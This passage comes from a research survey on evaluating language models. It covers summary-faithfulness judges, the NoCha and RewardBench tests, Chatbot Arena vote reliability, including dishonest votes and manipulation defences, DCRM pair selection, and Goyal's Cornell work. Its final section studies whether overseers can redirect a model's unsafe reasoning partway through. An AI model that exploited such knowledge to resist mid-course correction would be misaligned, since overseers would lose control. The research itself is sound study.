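| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The scores in the middle column make the judges look better than they are. Because nine claims in ten were faithful, a program that called every claim faithful would score 0.95 there without catching any errors. The right-hand column measures the ability that matters, detecting unfaithful claims, and even the best judge did poorly on it. Claude 3 Opus caught none of the unfaithful claims in its own summaries, though there were very few to catch.

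Half the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to disprove. One summary of a novel about a stolen manuscript described the dead author's mother confronting the thief. The reader objected that this never happens, which no single passage can prove. Older detectors compared a sentence with a short article, so this problem rarely arose. Readers also complained of important omissions in at least half of each model's summaries.

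*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test of LLMs based on the same difficulty. Readers of 67 novels wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so calling everything true scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. The best model in June 2024, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%, while people who had read the books gave the expected label for 148 of 152 single claims. According to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs from 13 more books that November and tested the stronger models on them. The 2024 scores are for early long-context models, and several generations of models have since succeeded GPT-4o.

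### Newer tests of judges and reward models

Tests of judges have become broader since LLMBar, which used five LLMs. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues compared 25 LLMs and 15 prompting methods on four human-labelled datasets. That scale matters because a prompt that helps one judge may not help another, as the LLMBar rules helped GPT-4 but not ChatGPT. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues criticize pairwise tests, in which a judge chooses between two answers, as oversimplified and a poor match for how developers use judges to improve models.

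RewardBench, a 2024 test of reward models, reused LLMBar's adversarial pairs. However, experiments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) showed that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse models after RLHF.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) replaced the first RewardBench with *RewardBench 2*, a harder test based on new prompts from people, and report that its scores do track performance in later use. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The format probably explains part of the drop, because the first RewardBench offered two answers per prompt, while most prompts in the new one have one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). If a reward model ranked any two answers correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would put the good answer ahead of all three bad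 ones only 73% of the time.

RewardBench 2 also includes prompts with several equally good answers. For example, 7 and 11 are both correct answers to a request for a prime number, so a reward model should score them about the same. If it scores 11 higher, RLHF will teach the LLM to prefer 11 for no reason. In the experiments for *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), four leading reward models still scored equally good answers too differently. Grouping nearby scores, so that small gaps no longer counted, gave all four a better balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones.

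## Testing human votes, LLM judges and preference pairs at Cornell, 2024–2026

At Cornell, Goyal and her co-authors began to examine the evidence that developers use to show that a new LLM is better than an old one. Much of it came from human votes on Chatbot Arena or from LLM judges that developers trusted because their rankings resembled the Arena's. They tested both the votes and the judges, and studied which preference pairs are worth training on.

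### Careless, dishonest and divided voters

By October 2024, unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast about two million votes. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each LLM, which determines its rank. The site's operators screen out bots and suspicious users, but these checks do little to filter out careless votes.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, estimated how far bad votes could distort the ranking. They took the largest set of votes the site had released, 55,000 comparisons among 64 models, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then replaced some of the votes, recalculated the ranking and tracked three models' positions. The table gives each model's rank, where 1 is best. "Dishonest" votes always favour the model in that row.

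| Model | Original | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random | 10% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions. Random votes pull every model's win rate towards 50%, which alone should leave the order roughly unchanged, so these shifts look mostly like chance. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% and rose five at 10%. The three models together appear in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so a few hundred altered votes can reorder models with similar scores. Random errors should cancel out better on the full site, which has far more votes, but dishonest votes would not cancel out because they all push the same way.

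The 10% is an assumption in both experiments. Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many visitors vote carelessly. In the experiment on dishonest votes, 10% of the collection is about 5,500 votes for one model, more than all the comparisons that involved any of the three models.

Even careful voters may disagree. The team asked four computer science undergraduates, all keen on the subject, to compare answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. For each of four pairings of models, they compared the answers on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the highest of the 20 agreement scores was 0.27, and five were below zero. The students agreed little even when one model was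 much stronger than the other.

This makes careless voters hard to find. A common check is to look for people who often disagree with everyone else, but on questions like these, conscientious people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of models instead, since people who differ over single answers tend to agree more on which models are better. They also propose asking voters to give reasons or mark particular passages, building reputations for users, and estimating reliability from behaviour on the page, as Goyal's 2018 study of crowd workers did. Most of these ideas would require more effort from volunteers, who might then stop voting.

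The authors want to keep votes that come down to taste. They argue that if the leading models answer many real questions about equally well, the ranking should reflect that. This becomes a problem when such questions dominate the votes and hide real differences in particular skills. One possible solution is to give more weight to the questions that best separate models.

The Chatbot Arena team commented on a draft of the paper. Its developers also worked on defences with the researchers behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The site already had bot protection, limits on voting rate and a check for malicious users, and the researchers calculated that the strengthened defences would make manipulation substantially more expensive. A real visitor who votes at random would probably still get past them. LMArena, which runs the site, did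 not discuss careless votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which responds to criticism about private tests of unreleased models and the share of open models in the ranking.

### When two models are nearly equal

Developers cannot wait for Chatbot Arena votes on every version of a model, so they use automatic tests. Xu, Gaur and colleagues write in *The Progress Illusion* (2025) that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, reported results only from one such test, AlpacaEval.

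The designers of such tests had checked them against Chatbot Arena and found high agreement. But the models in those checks ranged from weak to strong, which makes them fairly easy to put in order. A developer usually compares two versions of the same model, and their scores may differ by only a point or two. Xu and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that Deutsch, Dror and Roth had developed for summary metrics in 2022, and calculated Kendall's tau only for pairs of models with similar scores. Without ties, the formula is

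tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs compared)

Suppose people rank four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and an LLM judge gives them 50, 30, 30.5 and 10 points. The judge matches the human order on five of the six pairs and reverses B and C, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If only pairs the judge scores within two points of each other count, B and C are the only pair left and tau is −1. A developer who used the judge to choose between B and C would pick the one people ranked lower, even though tau across all six pairs is 0.67.

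The table shows the real results for five of the eight tests or test versions the team examined, with Chatbot Arena's ranking as the standard. Length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects for LLM judges' bias towards long answers.

| Test | All pairs | Within 2 points | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.869 | 0.196 | 0.517 | 0.730 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 | 0.616 | 0.763 |
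| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 0.633 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 | 0.555 | 0.739 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the test and the voters ranked about 93% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.196 means they agreed on about 60%, while guessing would give 50%. Recent papers typically report gains of about two points on these tests, so such a gain is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, has the same problem, with its tau falling from 0.788 overall to 0.349 for models within half a point of each other.

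Part of the difficulty comes from the fixed reference model, since AlpacaEval's score is the share of comparisons that a model wins against it. If the reference is far stronger than two weak models, both score close to zero, even if one is better than the other. The score may also be unreliable when the reference is almost identical to the model being tested, because the judge has few differences to assess.

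To separate this problem from the failings of LLM judges, Xu and colleagues used the 55,000 human votes. For each of ten reference models, they ranked models using only the votes that involved that reference. None of these rankings reached a tau of 0.6 with the official one. Each used only a fraction of the votes, which would lower agreement anyway. But GPT-4 Preview, which is also AlpacaEval's standard reference, had the most votes and the lowest tau, 0.40. Its ranking was the best of the ten for the top quarter of models but poor for the rest.

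AlpacaEval still ranked closely matched models poorly when the team changed the reference. The team ran its LLM judge on 46 models with 20 different references, from weak to strong, and grouped the references by strength. For models within two points of each other, the average tau of every group was between −0.01 and 0.14.

WildBench, another automatic test, averages the results from three references of different strengths. Its tau for models within two points was 0.455, compared with −0.43, −0.33 and 0 for the three references used individually. This apparently large improvement rests on few cases. According to the scores in the paper, only 11 of the 210 pairs of models were that close, and WildBench put eight of them in the same order as the voters. One more mistake would have lowered tau to 0.27. Three references also require three times as many comparisons as one. When the team gave AlpacaEval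 a mixture of references without increasing the number of comparisons, the results did not consistently improve.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current judges perform. Xu and colleagues also treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as correct, though they acknowledge the doubts Zhao's team had raised about it. Those doubts matter most when voters barely separate two models. The Arena may then have the models in the wrong order, and some of the LLM judges' apparent errors may be errors in the votes. Whether the judges or the votes are wrong, a developer cannot rely on such a small difference.

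Xu's team looked at which models a judge has to compare. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, study how well judges trained on one generation of models' answers grade answers from later or earlier models and answers to new questions. Tang, Goyal and colleagues had asked a similar question about factual-error detectors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluate judges on agreement, consistency and bias. Consistency alone is a poor guide, as GPT-4's results on LLMBar had suggested, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Xu and colleagues recommend testing an evaluator under the conditions in which people will use it. Malik and colleagues came closest to this when they checked RewardBench 2 against the use of reward models in RLHF and in picking the best of several answers.

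### Which pairs are worth learning from

The preference pairs used in DPO don't show why one answer was preferred, so the model can learn from any difference between the two. If the better answers in a dataset contain more emojis, the model may start using emojis. The length bias that Singhal and colleagues measured at UT Austin is another example.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a score for picking pairs that differ in quality and little else. DCRM stands for "distance-calibrated reward margin", and the formula is

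DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) ÷ (e + p + 1)

Here r is the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, and σ(r) is the Bradley–Terry probability for that margin. The edit distance, e, is the number of tokens that must change to turn one answer into the other, and p is the gap between the log-probabilities that the starting model gives the two answers. If two pairs have the same reward margin but e + p is 60 for one and 500 for the other, the closer pair scores about eight times as high (501 ÷ 61).

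Huang and Goyal trained small models with DPO on several kinds of preference pairs, using the same 60,000 prompts. The table shows each collection's average DCRM, on a relative scale, and the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after training. Before training, the win rates were 12.6% for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and 14.2% for Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

| Source of the two answers | Llama 2: DCRM | Llama 2: win rate | Llama 3.2: DCRM | Llama 3.2: win rate |
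|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model in training | 4.54 | 22.4% | 7.53 | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma 2 | 2.87 | 15.9% | 3.15 | 24.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 1.59 | 15.5% | 1.68 | 19.4% |
| One each from Gemma 2 and Mistral, reward model chooses | 1.13 | 14.1% | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| The same pairs, Gemma 2 always wins | 0.43 | 13.3% | 0.44 | 10.3% |

The last row shows the result of always labeling Gemma 2's answer as the better one, which a developer might do to save money because Gemma 2 was the stronger model. Llama 3.2 was worse after training on those labels than before. Gemma 2's answers differed from Mistral's in style as well as quality, for example by using more emojis, and the trained models picked up the style.

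Across a larger set of training runs, DCRM correlated moderately (0.59) with the improvement on AlpacaEval. This was only slightly stronger than the correlation for the probability gap alone (−0.55). The correlation for the reward margin alone was 0.43.

Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose training data. Developers often sample several answers to each prompt and pair the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest, which tends to produce pairs of very different answers. Their method, best-of-N² pairing, considers every possible pair and keeps the one with the highest DCRM. It needs no new answers if the developer already has several per prompt.

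AlpacaEval win rates rose in all six of the main comparisons. The smallest gain was 0.05 points, for Llama 2 trained on its own answers, probably because those answers were already very similar. The largest was 4.5 points, for Llama 3.2 trained on pairs from Gemma 2 and Mistral. The authors note that this comparison favors the new method, because the ordinary version had one answer from each model while the new version could choose among several. The other gains were between 1.9 and 2.7 points. Results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard also mostly improved, with a few small declines.

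GPT-4o-mini, an LLM judge, scored all three tests, so the gains reflect its preferences rather than people's. Most of the gains are also about the size at which Xu and colleagues found AlpacaEval unreliable. Scores rose in all six comparisons, which is more convincing than a single rise, but repeating the experiment cannot remove a bias that affects all of the judge's scores. Huang and Goyal tested the method mainly on general chat, with models that were small for their time and are now old.

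### Grants, students and other projects

Goyal's largest listed grant at Cornell is a $300,000 award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models*, running from July 2025 to June 2028. NSF gave her former adviser, Greg Durrett, the same amount for the UT Austin half of the project, with an end date of December 2025.

According to the project description, a factual, informative and safe answer can still be poor because it has the wrong format or too little detail. The researchers plan to list such faults, which they call evaluation concepts, including "lack of detail in a list". They will then train reward models to score answers on each concept, and use the scores to select training data and revise answers. According to NSF, they will release the list and the reward models publicly. The plan resembles Goyal's doctoral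 work on marking particular errors in summaries.

Goyal also won a 2025 award for "EvoLLM: Factual LLMs for an Evolving World", according to Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients*. In a related study, *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), Aochong Oliver Li and Goyal trained LLMs on documents containing new facts and found that the best standard method scored below 2% on questions that required reasoning from those facts. *RefreshKV* (2025), by Fangyuan Xu, Goyal and Eunsol Choi, helps models write long texts faster by having them consult a small part of their input in most steps and the whole input occasionally.

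Junior researchers at Cornell led most of this work. Tianruo Rose Xu was first author of *The Progress Illusion*, Chengyu Huang of *DCRM*, and Li of the study on new facts. In June 2024 Goyal gave an introductory talk on generative AI at Weill Cornell Medicine, and that autumn she taught a course on advanced language technologies. She also invited applications on her website for several new doctoral positions.

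AI safety comes up in the group's research mainly as a reason to study how models reason together. Many recent LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) asked what happens when some of that reasoning comes from another source. They give three reasons to study this: smaller models could take over routine steps, several models could explore more ideas, and a human or model overseer could redirect unsafe reasoning without stopping it.

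To test whether models recover from a distraction, they took maths problems that all 15 open models in the study could reliably solve. They cut off a model's working and inserted the start of its working on a different problem. On average, the models then reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best ordinary maths scores, recovered in 33.4% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. Models trained on another model's reasoning also inherited its weakness at recovering, even when every training example was correct.

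Good guidance did not help the models much either. Li and Goyal gave ten of them the opening steps of a stronger model's solution to maths problems that the models could rarely or never solve alone. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems common to all ten. This is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to correct a model partway through, though failing to finish a hard proof is different from ignoring an instruction to avoid harm. The experiments measured only whether answers were right. Li and Goyal suggest using the same method to test whether a model rejects unsafe reasoning from a collaborator.
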